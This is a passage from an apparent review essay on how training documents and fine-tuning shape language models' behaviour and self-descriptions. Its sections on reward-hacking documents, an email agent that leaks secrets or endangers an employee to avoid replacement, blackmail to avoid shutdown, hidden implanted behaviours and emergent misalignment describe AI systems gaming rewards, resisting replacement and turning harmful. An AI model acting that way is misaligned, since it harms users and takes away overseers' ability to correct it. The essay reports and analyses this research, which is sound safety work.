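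Meinke and Evans tested whether the models had only learned to put the word "female" near the word "Italy". They asked for teachers from the country's capital city instead, and in another test they removed the words "male" and "female" from the statements. The effects shrank but mostly remained. This is good evidence that the models used what the statements meant, but didn't use it much when examples pointed the other way.

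### Documents about cheating

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used large collections of documents instead of single sentences. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as by overwriting the tests meant to check a program. They generated one set of documents in which Claude, Anthropic's model, often reward hacks and another in which it never does. Both sets discussed the behavior without giving examples of it. They continued training several of Anthropic's base models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks where cheating could raise their score.

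In the largest model, the first set raised reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses and the second lowered it to 3.5%. In a base model from the Haiku line, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. One of the larger models showed no increase after reading about a cheating Claude. The measure is also loose, since one criterion was whether a description of an artwork used pretentious language, which an honest model might do too.

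The models' written reasoning changed more than their actions did. The share of responses in which the largest model reasoned about maximizing its reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3%, but it also rose, to 2.2%, after the documents about a Claude that never cheats. Some of those documents included the argument that doing what the user wants is the best way to earn reward, and the model evidently learned to think about reward along with the advice against cheating.

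Realistic post-training removed most of the harm. Attempts to overwrite tests, already rare (0.09% of cases, against 0.02% without the documents), fell to about zero. Smaller effects, such as a tendency to agree with the user's politics, persisted through some kinds of post-training but not others.

One follow-up suggests that the documents still affected the models after the behavior had disappeared. Hu and colleagues post-trained models until they showed very little reasoning about reward, then trained them in a toy environment that rewarded cheating. All the models learned to cheat more, but those that had earlier read about a cheating Claude also became much more inclined to reason about reward. As with the German film reviews, reading about a behavior had little visible effect until later training made the behavior useful. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and they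 used far more text on the subject than a model would ordinarily encounter.

### One set of cheeses, two values

In 2026 researchers began to use this delayed effect on purpose. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, note that examples of good behavior rarely determine what a model should learn from them. In their example, a model trained on chats where an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie, could learn to like affordable things, American things, or just those cheeses.

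A Model Spec is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. Midtraining is training that comes between pretraining and post-training, and here it was a form of synthetic document fine-tuning. The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers wrote two Specs. One explained the cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, the other by a fondness for American culture.
2. They generated documents discussing each Spec and trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on each set.
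3. They fine-tuned both copies on the same chats about cheese.
4. They asked both about subjects that the chats never touched.

The first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents and on general instruction-following, but not on the cheese chats, showed the same values more weakly.

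Probability theory gives an idealized picture of why this works. If A is the hypothesis that the assistant values affordability and B the hypothesis that it values American things, then

P(A | chats) / P(B | chats) = [ P(chats | A) / P(chats | B) ] × [ P(A) / P(B) ]

Both values predict the cheese chats equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the chats favor neither value. The documents can still favor one, because they change the second ratio, the odds before the model sees any chats. Nobody has shown that a network computes anything like this, but the formula predicts that documents should matter most when the examples are ambiguous and that their influence should fade quickly when the examples aren't.

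Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. The model works as a company's email agent, learns from the messages that the company may replace it, and can try to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The Spec for this experiment gave reasons for accepting replacement. It explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means, and it drew on Buddhist thought about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary single-question conversations consistent with the Spec, with no email and no threat of replacement.

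| Training | Qwen2.5 32B, harmful actions | Qwen3 32B, harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations that include written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues report that neither documents nor conversations alone came close to the combination. That describes Qwen2.5 better than Qwen3, which got as low as 14% with conversations that included reasoning. The gap also depends on the number of conversations, which the researchers varied from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed only about one-fortieth as many conversations to do equally well. But with 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 got close to zero harmful actions without the documents. In this test, the documents mostly reduced the number of examples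 the model needed.

The content of the documents also mattered. Li and colleagues compared a Spec that only stated five rules with one that also explained the reasons for them and one that broke them into many detailed rules, using the same amount of training text for each. After training on the bare rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful action 20% of the time. The detailed rules cut this to 12% and the explanations to 2%.

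### Gemini, Claude and an OpenAI model

Shortly afterwards, researchers at Google DeepMind tried a similar method on Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. They listed some good traits, then generated documents about a world in which Gemini has them and chats in which an assistant shows them. The tests were deliberately unlike the chats. In one, Gemini played a therapist whose client kept pressing it to agree with his delusions. In another, a second model spent five turns trying to make Gemini violate a trait.

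Chat fine-tuning improved results on every alignment test, with gains ranging from mild to large. Training on documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the gain from chats. Documents most clearly improved what the model could state. When asked an open question such as "What are three important values?", models trained on documents named the listed traits much more often than models trained only on chats. Early in the project, documents only taught models to recall the traits, which they didn't reliably show in conversation. The team spent weeks getting no benefit from documents, and training on them often damaged other abilities. It eventually found documents that worked, but didn't systematically test why they did.

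The chats also had side effects. An early attempt to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague led it to ask for clarification about "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but nearly all of them ended in a clarifying question, so the model learned to ask one whatever the request. A description can state the condition in a clause ("when the request is vague"), but examples convey it only if some of them show the model not asking.

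In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report the strongest evidence that training on documents can change a model's behavior. They trained a Claude base model on stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the character it wants the model to have. They then trained it only on generic chat data, without adding examples of resisting temptation. In a test where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, it did so 19% of the time, compared with 65% without the documents.

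One proposed explanation that fits many of these results is that models learn facts from documents during pretraining, so they are used to taking in information that way, and chat data then teaches them how to use those facts. Models remembered the documents' content less well when it was rewritten as chats in which the assistant recited it. Across the experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. This correlation doesn't show that recall caused the better behavior, since more training on documents could improve both.

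A result of 19% is still a lot of blackmail. The stories also complicate the comparison, because a story in which an AI faces a hard choice and explains its decision is itself a demonstration, even if no user appears in it. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", so it still treated some of what it had read as information about someone called Claude rather than about itself.

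The least encouraging result comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. OpenAI trained a model the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, on about 340 million tokens of articles and fiction about AIs that choose well when they could misbehave. It trained a second copy on documents about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither. All three then received training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst. In realistic conversations and agent tasks, the documents made no consistent difference, and on one benchmark the model trained on bad examples did better.

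These documents were about fictional AIs, while Li and colleagues' documents discussed a Spec for the model itself and explained the reasons behind it. OpenAI also left out the demonstrations that Li and colleagues found necessary. Either difference could explain the result.

### A few examples against millions of words

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how training on documents and training on sample assignments interact when they conflict. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a Charter with rules about skill and taking turns, and another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then on 8,192 sample assignments. In every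 sample, the right crew under the Charter was also the cheapest, but in the test cases it was not.

The model trained on the Charter documents followed the Charter in 90% of the test cases, and the one trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew in 92%. So far this repeats the cheese experiment. The researchers then changed 164 of the 8,192 samples to show the cheapest crew being chosen against the Charter.

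| Documents | Follows the Charter, all samples ambiguous | Follows the Charter, 2% of samples favor profit |
|---|---|---|
| About the Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% |

With the profit documents, the share of cheapest-crew choices fell from 92% to 46% when 2% of samples favored the Charter, so the effect of those documents was somewhat more robust.

The formula above roughly predicts that 164 short examples can undo 190 million tokens of documents. Seeking profit fits all 8,192 samples, while following the Charter fits all but those 164. Suppose that the documents had made the Charter a thousand times more likely than profit, and that a clerk of either kind picks the wrong crew 5% of the time. Each conflicting sample is then 19 times (0.95/0.05) more likely under the profit rule. Three of them multiply the odds in favor of profit by 19³, or 6,859, so an ideal reasoner would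 find profit the more likely explanation after seeing only three of the 164.

This model's conduct had moved to the other side, but it still did about as well on a quiz about the Charter's rules, still recited the Charter when asked how it would pick a crew, and still claimed to prefer following rules to making money. An ideal reasoner would also have changed what it said about itself.

Descriptions were a poor substitute for examples even when the two agreed. In another experiment, the examples followed the Charter but depended on only five of its seven rules for choosing a crew. GLM-4.5-Air learned those five almost perfectly. In cases that depended on the other two, which appeared only in documents, it followed the Charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without documents about the Charter. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.

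About two-thirds of the documents' effect on Gemma 3 12B depended on worked cases, in which a clerk applies the rules to named crews. Baines and colleagues replaced all of these cases with the same amount of general description. After training on ambiguous samples, the model followed the Charter 37% of the time instead of 65%, compared with 22% for the model that had read unrelated text.

The effect also depended on the post-training method. When the researchers taught the task to a Gemma 4 model by reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the Charter documents made a difference of only 8 percentage points. With written reasoning, the model often used the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then chose the cheapest one. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

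Most of these results come from a single training run in one invented world, and the researchers expect that AI companies have better methods than the public ones used in these experiments.

### One constant vector

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of Gemma 3 12B to explain how fine-tuning on one kind of text can change behavior in situations that the text never shows. They studied several kinds of fine-tuning. In one, the model learned always to take the safe option, or always the risky one, in a range of invented scenarios. In others, a code name replaced a city or a mathematical function, and the model had to work out what the name stood for.

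They used LoRA on a single MLP layer. For an input x to that layer, the correction adds the vector BAx, where A and B are LoRA's two thin matrices. In principle the network can add a different vector for every input. Wang and colleagues compared the vectors at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of them lay along the same line. The correction was behaving roughly like

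new output = old output + v

with almost the same v whatever the text was about.

Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the LoRA correction with a single added vector. Vectors extracted from the correction reproduced some of the effect, though less reliably. A vector trained from scratch matched or beat LoRA on the tasks where LoRA had worked. For the model trained to play safe, the vocabulary items closest to the extracted vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. They suggest that the base model already had a direction for caution, which many parts of the network use, and that fine-tuning strengthened it. This would explain the broad generalization, because every part that uses the direction is affected.

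Adding the same vector regardless of the prompt can still make a model's behavior depend on the prompt. In one task, the model had to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. Adding one vector to the last token in every case achieved this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The later layers apparently combined the vector with information that attention had drawn from the prompt, so its effect depended on whether the trigger was present.

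The evidence doesn't directly cover Pangolin or Model Specs. Wang and colleagues trained models on choices, distances and numbers, and mostly tested whether the models could state what the examples had in common. For the code names, LoRA across all layers failed, and they reported results for the single layer that worked best. It is reasonable to guess that training on documents about a character also amounts to a simple push along an existing direction, but this still needs testing.

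### Inference or a shift in tendency?

When a model replies in German as Pangolin, it may be reasoning that it is Pangolin, that Pangolin answers in German, and that it should therefore answer in German. Or its training may have made German more likely wherever the name appears, without any step that resembles reasoning. Both explanations predict German replies from Pangolin, but their predictions differ in other cases.

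A single vector added to every prompt can't explain the seven chatbots' different behaviors, because it would push all of them toward the same one. But in the code-name tasks, Wang and colleagues added their vector only at the tokens of the code name. A network could do the same for "Pangolin". This would be a key-value association, with the name as the key and a push toward German as the value. It couldn't be the same association that lets the model state the fact, though, because the small models in Berglund and colleagues' experiment could state the facts but mostly didn't show the behavior.

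Several results look like shifts in tendency. Documents about an honest Claude made a model think more about reward, and a model that learned German reviews through Pangolin also used German under other names. In both cases, the effect spread beyond the conditions given in the training text, which wouldn't happen if the model were making a valid inference from that text.

Other results are hard to explain unless the model makes some use of the text's meaning. The schoolteacher statements affected answers to prompts that named only a capital city. To reply in German as "Latent's AI assistant", the model had to combine two documents that shared only the name Pangolin, a chatbot that no prompt named. In Li and colleagues' agent test, giving reasons was better than adding rules at stopping the model from bending its own policy, even with the same amount of text.

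The cheese experiment fits both accounts. The model may have read that it likes cream cheese for its low price and concluded that it likes cheap things in general. Or the documents may have linked those cheeses to affordability, so that training on the cheeses also strengthened everything linked to them. To test which is right, a researcher could tell the finished model that cream cheese is now a luxury and Brie is cheap. A model that acts on the reason should switch to Brie, while one with a strengthened taste for both cream cheese and cheap things would have conflicting preferences.

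Meinke and Evans raise a possibility that blurs the line between the accounts. A model might recall a fact and reason from it when it answers, or the reasoning might in effect happen during training, with only the conclusion stored. In the second case, an inference has produced a tendency, and the model would keep acting on that conclusion even if someone later corrected the fact.

### What the need for demonstrations shows

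These studies show that a model can know about a behavior without reliably adopting it, and that its behavior can change while its knowledge stays the same. Documents taught early versions of the Gemini model a list of traits that it didn't reliably act on, and 164 sample assignments reversed GLM's choices without changing what it knew about the Charter.

A base model may also need demonstrations simply to learn how a conversation goes, whatever it has learned from documents about an assistant. That would explain why generic chats were enough to bring out much of the effect in Claude, and it fits Ryle's view that having a fact includes knowing how to use it. But it can't explain the Charter results, because GLM had learned to follow instructions and assign crews, and it still followed undemonstrated rules only about half the time.

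The cheese experiment shows another limit on the independence of knowledge and dispositions. Two models trained on identical demonstrations developed different dispositions because of what they had read beforehand. Knowledge that has little effect on its own can determine what a model learns next. Suppose two models warn patients about warfarin equally often, but one has read that warnings prevent bleeding and the other that they prevent lawsuits. If a developer then trains both on the same new examples of warnings, the first might start warning about a dangerous herbal remedy that no regulator covers, and the second might start adding disclaimers to vitamin tablets. Before that training, a test of how often they warn would find no difference between them. Similarly, post-training had nearly eliminated reasoning about reward in Hu and colleagues' models, and the effect of what they had read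 about Claude reappeared only when a new environment began to reward cheating.

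## Can a model state what it was only trained to do?

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior, without any description of it, and then asked the models about themselves. Models that had learned to pick the riskier of two options described themselves as risk-seeking when asked how they choose between lotteries. The conversation contained none of their earlier choices, so the models couldn't infer the answer from those.

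### Risky choices, insecure code and a word game

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models with 9 to 32 billion weights:

- Risky choices: the model prefers, for example, a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one.
- Insecure code: the model writes programs with security flaws.
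- Make Me Say: the model steers a conversation until the user utters a target word, such as "ring", without using the word itself or revealing its aim.

The researchers then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" or had the model pick, from a list of ten, the word it would try to get the user to say. They had trained the models in three ways: with LoRA in every layer; with a rank-1 LoRA in a single layer, which can only add multiples of one fixed vector; or with one trained vector added to the activations and the weights unchanged. The table gives the share of answers that matched the trained behavior.

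| Behavior | LoRA, all layers | Rank-1 LoRA, one layer | One added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The single-layer figures come from whichever layer worked best, and there are no figures for untrained models to compare them with. Swapping the vectors between tasks gives a rough baseline. Vectors from the code task produced risk-seeking self-descriptions in about 11% of answers, and vectors from the risk task produced insecure-code self-descriptions in about 20%. So there was no general-purpose vector for self-description.

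Some of the questions also made the task easy by naming the possible answers. Open questions are much harder. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues asked models with implanted behaviors whether they had any unusual characteristics. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion weights each described the implanted behavior less than 10% of the time.

Models are also poor at describing tendencies from their ordinary training. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models given only a description of a situation predicted their own behavior with a correlation of 0.04. They did somewhat better (0.16) when asked about AI agents in general.

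### A hundred characters with random tastes

"Risk-seeking" is a common phrase for a common trait. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested something that no ready-made phrase covers. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two options of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth. A character prefers the option with the higher score

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

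where the x's are the option's attributes, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the w's are weights drawn at random between −100 and 100. Suppose Macbeth's weight is −100 for ceiling height and 60 for floor space, and the others are zero. A condo with 0.9 and 0.8 on these attributes scores −90 + 48 = −42, and one with 0.3 and 0.2 scores −30 + 12 = −18. He takes the small one with low ceilings, which common sense wouldn't predict.

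The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices per character. The training text never stated how heavily each character weighed each attribute. The researchers estimated the weights each model actually used from new choices, then asked it in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 before fine-tuning. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation, so the reports were informative but rough. Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75.

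Models can learn to make the choices long before they can accurately report the preferences behind them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026). All sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion weights, began to report its learned preferences accurately. After 1,000 training steps, a tuned version of that model made choices that correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, while its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training had included no reports. In the 4-billion and 8-billion models, the reports tended to correlate negatively with the choices, and the researchers can't explain why.

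### Naming a chatbot from its conduct

A model may also have to connect behavior with a description it learned earlier. This takes abduction, or inference to the best explanation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it has rained. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on questions and answers about Pangolin, the invented chatbot that replies in German, and two others. Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training text contained no sample replies from any of the three. The researchers then placed sample replies in a conversation, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name and how it behaves.

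GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after seeing one or more German replies, compared with 49% after seeing none. It didn't identify Albatross or Axolotl, and it named Axolotl less often after seeing Axolotl's style than before. GPT-4o-mini identified none of the three. The models were better at describing the behavior, but that proves little because they could see the sample replies.

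In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a growing share of words that begin with vowels. A version already trained on text about Axolotl reached a 50% share after four rounds, while a version without that training needed all seven. As with the German film reviews, training on a description first made the behavior easier to learn.

The model called itself Axolotl more often during the first two rounds, then less and less. From the sixth round, it used the name less often than before the fine-tuning began, even though its behavior had become more like Axolotl's. It could have given the name in Axolotl's style, since every word of "I am Axolotl" begins with a vowel. Imran and colleagues suggest that the later rounds may have made the model forget the earlier facts.

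They propose two explanations for the Pangolin result. The model may go from German replies to the description "answers in German" and then to the name, or training may have placed the name and the description so close together in the network that German text activates both. Only the first process would let a model work out which chatbot did not write the replies, and the experiments didn't include such a question.

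### Access or a common cause

A model that reports its own behavior might have access to its disposition. Or training might have shifted something general that affects both its choices and its self-descriptions, which would make the report a further effect of training and not knowledge. Betley and colleagues left both possibilities open. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, draw the difference as two causal paths:

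- access: training → disposition → report
- bypass: training → disposition, and separately training → report

If a model's report about itself depends on its disposition, the report should change when the disposition does, while a stored sentence such as "I am risk-seeking" would stay the same. To tell the two apart, researchers need to change the disposition without directly affecting the report, and Morris and Plunkett point out that few interventions are that precise.

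The experiments with added vectors don't settle whether the model is introspecting. Wang and colleagues trained a vector only on risky or safe choices, and it also produced the matching self-description. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a sign of an introspective mechanism. But a vector that favors risk in general would make the model more likely to answer "risk" to "risk or safety?", whoever the question is about. A useful control would be to ask the same questions about another assistant, but the sample questions Bozoukov and colleagues give are all about the model itself.

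A failed replication also supports the common-cause reading. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only after a trigger, but it couldn't report that it had one, whereas Betley and colleagues' models had done better at this. A model with access to its own disposition might be expected to detect the trigger condition, but a general push toward risk contains no information about that condition.

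The random weights rule out the simplest version of the common-cause reading, because no single push toward a familiar concept could produce the right five numbers for each of 100 characters. The delay in the Qwen3 model also counts against it, because if one change moved both the choices and the reports, they should have improved at the same time.

### What changes when the reports become accurate

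To find out what had changed between steps 1,000 and 3,000, Atkinson and colleagues removed the LoRA corrections layer by layer. The later version depended on corrections five or six layers earlier than the step-1,000 version did. They suspect that a network can describe a preference only if it is stored early enough for the network's existing mechanisms for putting things into words to use it. To test this, they retrained a 14-billion-parameter model that had reported badly, changing only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate.

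They then trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character. One adapter sat on top of the early version of the model and the other on top of the late version. For each adapter, they estimated how much every part contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two lists of scores, a and b, by

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If three parts have scores of (3, 0, 1) for choosing and (2, 0, 1) for reporting, the cosine similarity is 7/√50, or about 0.99. If the reporting scores are (0, 3, 1) instead, it is 0.1. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

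The researchers checked these estimates by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the other. Models that reported accurately needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same effect. So the same weights contributed to the choice and the report. This evidence is limited because the two groups overlapped and also differed in how long the underlying model had trained, which alone might affect the similarity.

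The link between self-description and behavior is much weaker in models without such training. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, added vectors to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They measured behavior with two gambling games, in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon, and self-description with two questionnaires. They counted an effect only if it clearly exceeded those of random vectors. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people had an effect in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests and none of the 40 game tests. Vectors built from the model's own choices had an effect in all 16 game tests but barely changed the questionnaire answers.

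Combining a vector of each kind with opposite signs moved reported and actual risk-taking in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. This is strong evidence that the two can change separately. It is weaker evidence about a general disposition toward risk, because a vector from one game kept only 7% of its effect on the other and may have encoded little more than turning over cards. Wang and colleagues' training covered many kinds of scenario, so a general shift toward risk may have been the easiest way to fit them all.

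Retraining can also separate a model's behavior from its description of that behavior. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers, which made them broadly harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71, and the models' ratings of their own harmfulness rose sharply, to 0.62. After further training on correct answers, the self-ratings fell to 0.14, but harmfulness fell only to 0.43. Most of this gap was in the two smaller models, and scoring harmfulness by the worst of ten replies probably widened it. The correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was still 0.79 across all 15 versions, including some trained on insecure code, so a high correlation doesn't rule out a model that rates itself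 as mostly harmless when it isn't.

### When the act and the statement share a cause

In the late Qwen3 model, it is hard to tell whether reports depend on the disposition or only share a cause with it. Choices and reports both draw on stored preferences, but if those preferences are the disposition, the reports also depend on it. Edmund's case is different, because he believed the ice on the pond was thin only because of a friend's lucky guess. A model would be in his position if its reports matched its choices by a separate route. Atkinson and colleagues consider it possible that some of their accurate reporters with low similarity scores are such cases.

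If the same weights produce a behavior and the model's description of it, the two are not stored independently. For example, if learning from examples to warn people about warfarin also leads a model to describe itself as cautious, undoing that change to the weights should remove both the warnings and the self-description. But the early Qwen3 model had the preferences without reporting them accurately, and the self-descriptions of the smaller GPT-4.1 models changed more than their behavior. Fine-tuning on a behavior therefore doesn't guarantee this link, which depends on the model and its training.

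A model may also have the information needed to describe a trained behavior even if it doesn't describe it. Shenoy and colleagues trained a single LoRA adapter on hundreds of models with known behaviors, so that adding it to a model would make the model describe its own behaviors. They then applied it to 56 other models whose developers had trained them to hide an implanted behavior, and 50 of them gave at least some correct descriptions. However, in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found some behaviors that models with the adapter never described correctly. In those cases, more than 95% of the answers described behaviors the model didn't have.

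Kutsyk and Zieliński built their own adapter for each model by keeping the activation direction linked to the hidden behavior active while the model described itself. A random direction produced no correct reports. The behavior's direction could make the model perform the behavior instead of describing it, for instance by replying in French instead of reporting that it switches to French. To prevent this, they added a second direction that separates describing a behavior in plain English from performing it.

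## Is a disposition knowledge of how a character acts?

Models trained on risky choices could often describe themselves as risk-seeking, and a model that had only read that Pangolin answers in German sometimes answered in German. One theory explains both results by treating a disposition as a form of knowledge. A language model learns from its training text how different kinds of people talk and act. On this theory, a chat model warns users about warfarin because it has learned that the character who answers users is careful. The disposition would be information about that character, much as "Paris is the capital of France" is information about a city.

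Researchers use the word "persona" for a character whose words and behavior a model can produce. In a chat model, the Assistant is the persona that answers the user.

### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

Text from the web contradicts itself because people who disagree wrote it, so a network that predicts it well has to keep track of what sort of person is writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements (type A), some believed another set (type B), and the rest believed both sets, even where the sets contradicted each other (type O). Each article consisted of ten statements by one author, without a label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles.

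The network then wrote articles. About a third fitted a type A author, about a third fitted type B, and the rest fitted only type O, so it had kept the author types separate instead of blending them. A linear probe on its activations halfway through an article identified the author's type 98% of the time. When Andreas set the activations to their average for type A articles, the network wrote type A text 89% of the time.

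He concluded that the network can act like a type A author but isn't one. The authors it imitates have views on the disputed statements, but the network has none of its own. He claimed that real language models sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the text that follows.

Other writers made a similar point in 2022 by comparing a language model to a simulation of physics. Physical laws apply equally to a burglar and the officer chasing him. A network trained only to predict text can likewise produce the burglar's plans or the officer's, depending on how the text begins. What a network can portray is therefore separate from any goal of its own.

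### The persona selection model

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (February 2026) develops this idea into a theory of chat models. Its core claim is that post-training refines a character without changing what kind of thing it is. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate real people, fictional characters and science-fiction robots. Even a base model can continue the assistant's lines in a dialogue with a user. Post-training makes that assistant more knowledgeable and helpful, roughly within the range of characters the model could already portray. One can therefore predict what a chat model will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

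The theory explains some behavior that no developer would have asked for. Claude once told Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and a tie. If the Assistant is built out of human characters, the model will sometimes describe it as having a body and clothes.

Its proponents also list several things that the theory does not claim:

- It doesn't claim that the Assistant's character explains everything a chat model does.
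- It allows post-training to teach new abilities, such as the format for sending requests to other software.
- It doesn't treat the Assistant as one consistent character. Post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and the conversation affects which of them appears.
- It doesn't claim that a model always stays in character or portrays the character well.

Some evidence from networks' activations fits the claim that post-training draws on what a model learned in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining, and that adding these early directions to the activations still changes the same traits after post-training. *The Assistant Axis* describes a direction that measures how far a model is operating as its usual Assistant. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or ones that press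 a model to reflect on its own workings, tend to move it away from this state, and it may then behave strangely or harmfully. Keeping the activations within a fixed range along the direction made the models more stable. These results identify directions for traits that persist through training, but a direction for caution could just as easily make cautious words more likely as encode knowledge about a cautious character.

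### Training examples as evidence

The formal core of the theory is Bayes' rule. Pretraining gives each hypothesis about the Assistant a starting probability, or prior, and each training example changes it:

P(character | example) = P(example | character) × P(character) / P(example)

Suppose there are only three hypotheses: the Assistant is helpful, careless or malicious. The example is a piece of code with a security flaw that the Assistant doesn't mention. All the numbers here are invented.

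| Character | Prior | Chance of writing the flaw | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Careless | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Malicious | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

The figures after one example come from multiplying each prior by the chance of writing the flaw, which gives 0.009, 0.016 and 0.012, and then dividing each product by their sum, 0.037. The results are 0.24, 0.43 and 0.32. The second example repeats the calculation with those figures as the priors.

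After the two examples, malice is the most likely explanation, and this affects more than code. Suppose that a malicious Assistant would answer "I'm bored" with something dangerous half the time, and that the other Assistants never would. The chance of a dangerous answer has then risen from 1% to 34%, although neither example involved boredom.

Now suppose the user had asked for the flaw, perhaps to teach a security class. All three characters would be about equally likely to write it, say with probability 0.9. The products are 0.81, 0.072 and 0.018. Dividing them by their sum, 0.9, returns the original priors, so the same code is no longer evidence about which character wrote it.

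The formula creates a difficulty for the theory if there is a fourth character, who puts flaws in code but is kind in every other way. If her prior is one in a billion and she writes the flaw every time, each example multiplies her odds against the malicious character by 1/0.6, so she becomes more likely than him after 33 examples. An ideal reasoner with thousands of examples would settle on her, and the harm would stay within code. The theory has to explain why training doesn't end there. Perhaps a network has no ready way to portray someone so unlike the people in its training text. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026 that broad misbehavior is the easier solution for a model to learn, which would help the theory.

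### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, with answers that included praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when Betley and colleagues trained on secure answers to the same requests, so fine-tuning on code alone wasn't the cause.

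Most of the model's answers were still normal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known figure of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions the original researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models twice each. Only two were clearly misaligned both times, and both were among the largest, with more than 200 billion weights. One was DeepSeek-V3.1. When trained on secure code, it completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship", but when trained on insecure code, it described confronting the person with a gun. Larger models can probably portray a wider range of characters, so the pattern is consistent with the theory, but large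 models differ from small ones in many other ways.

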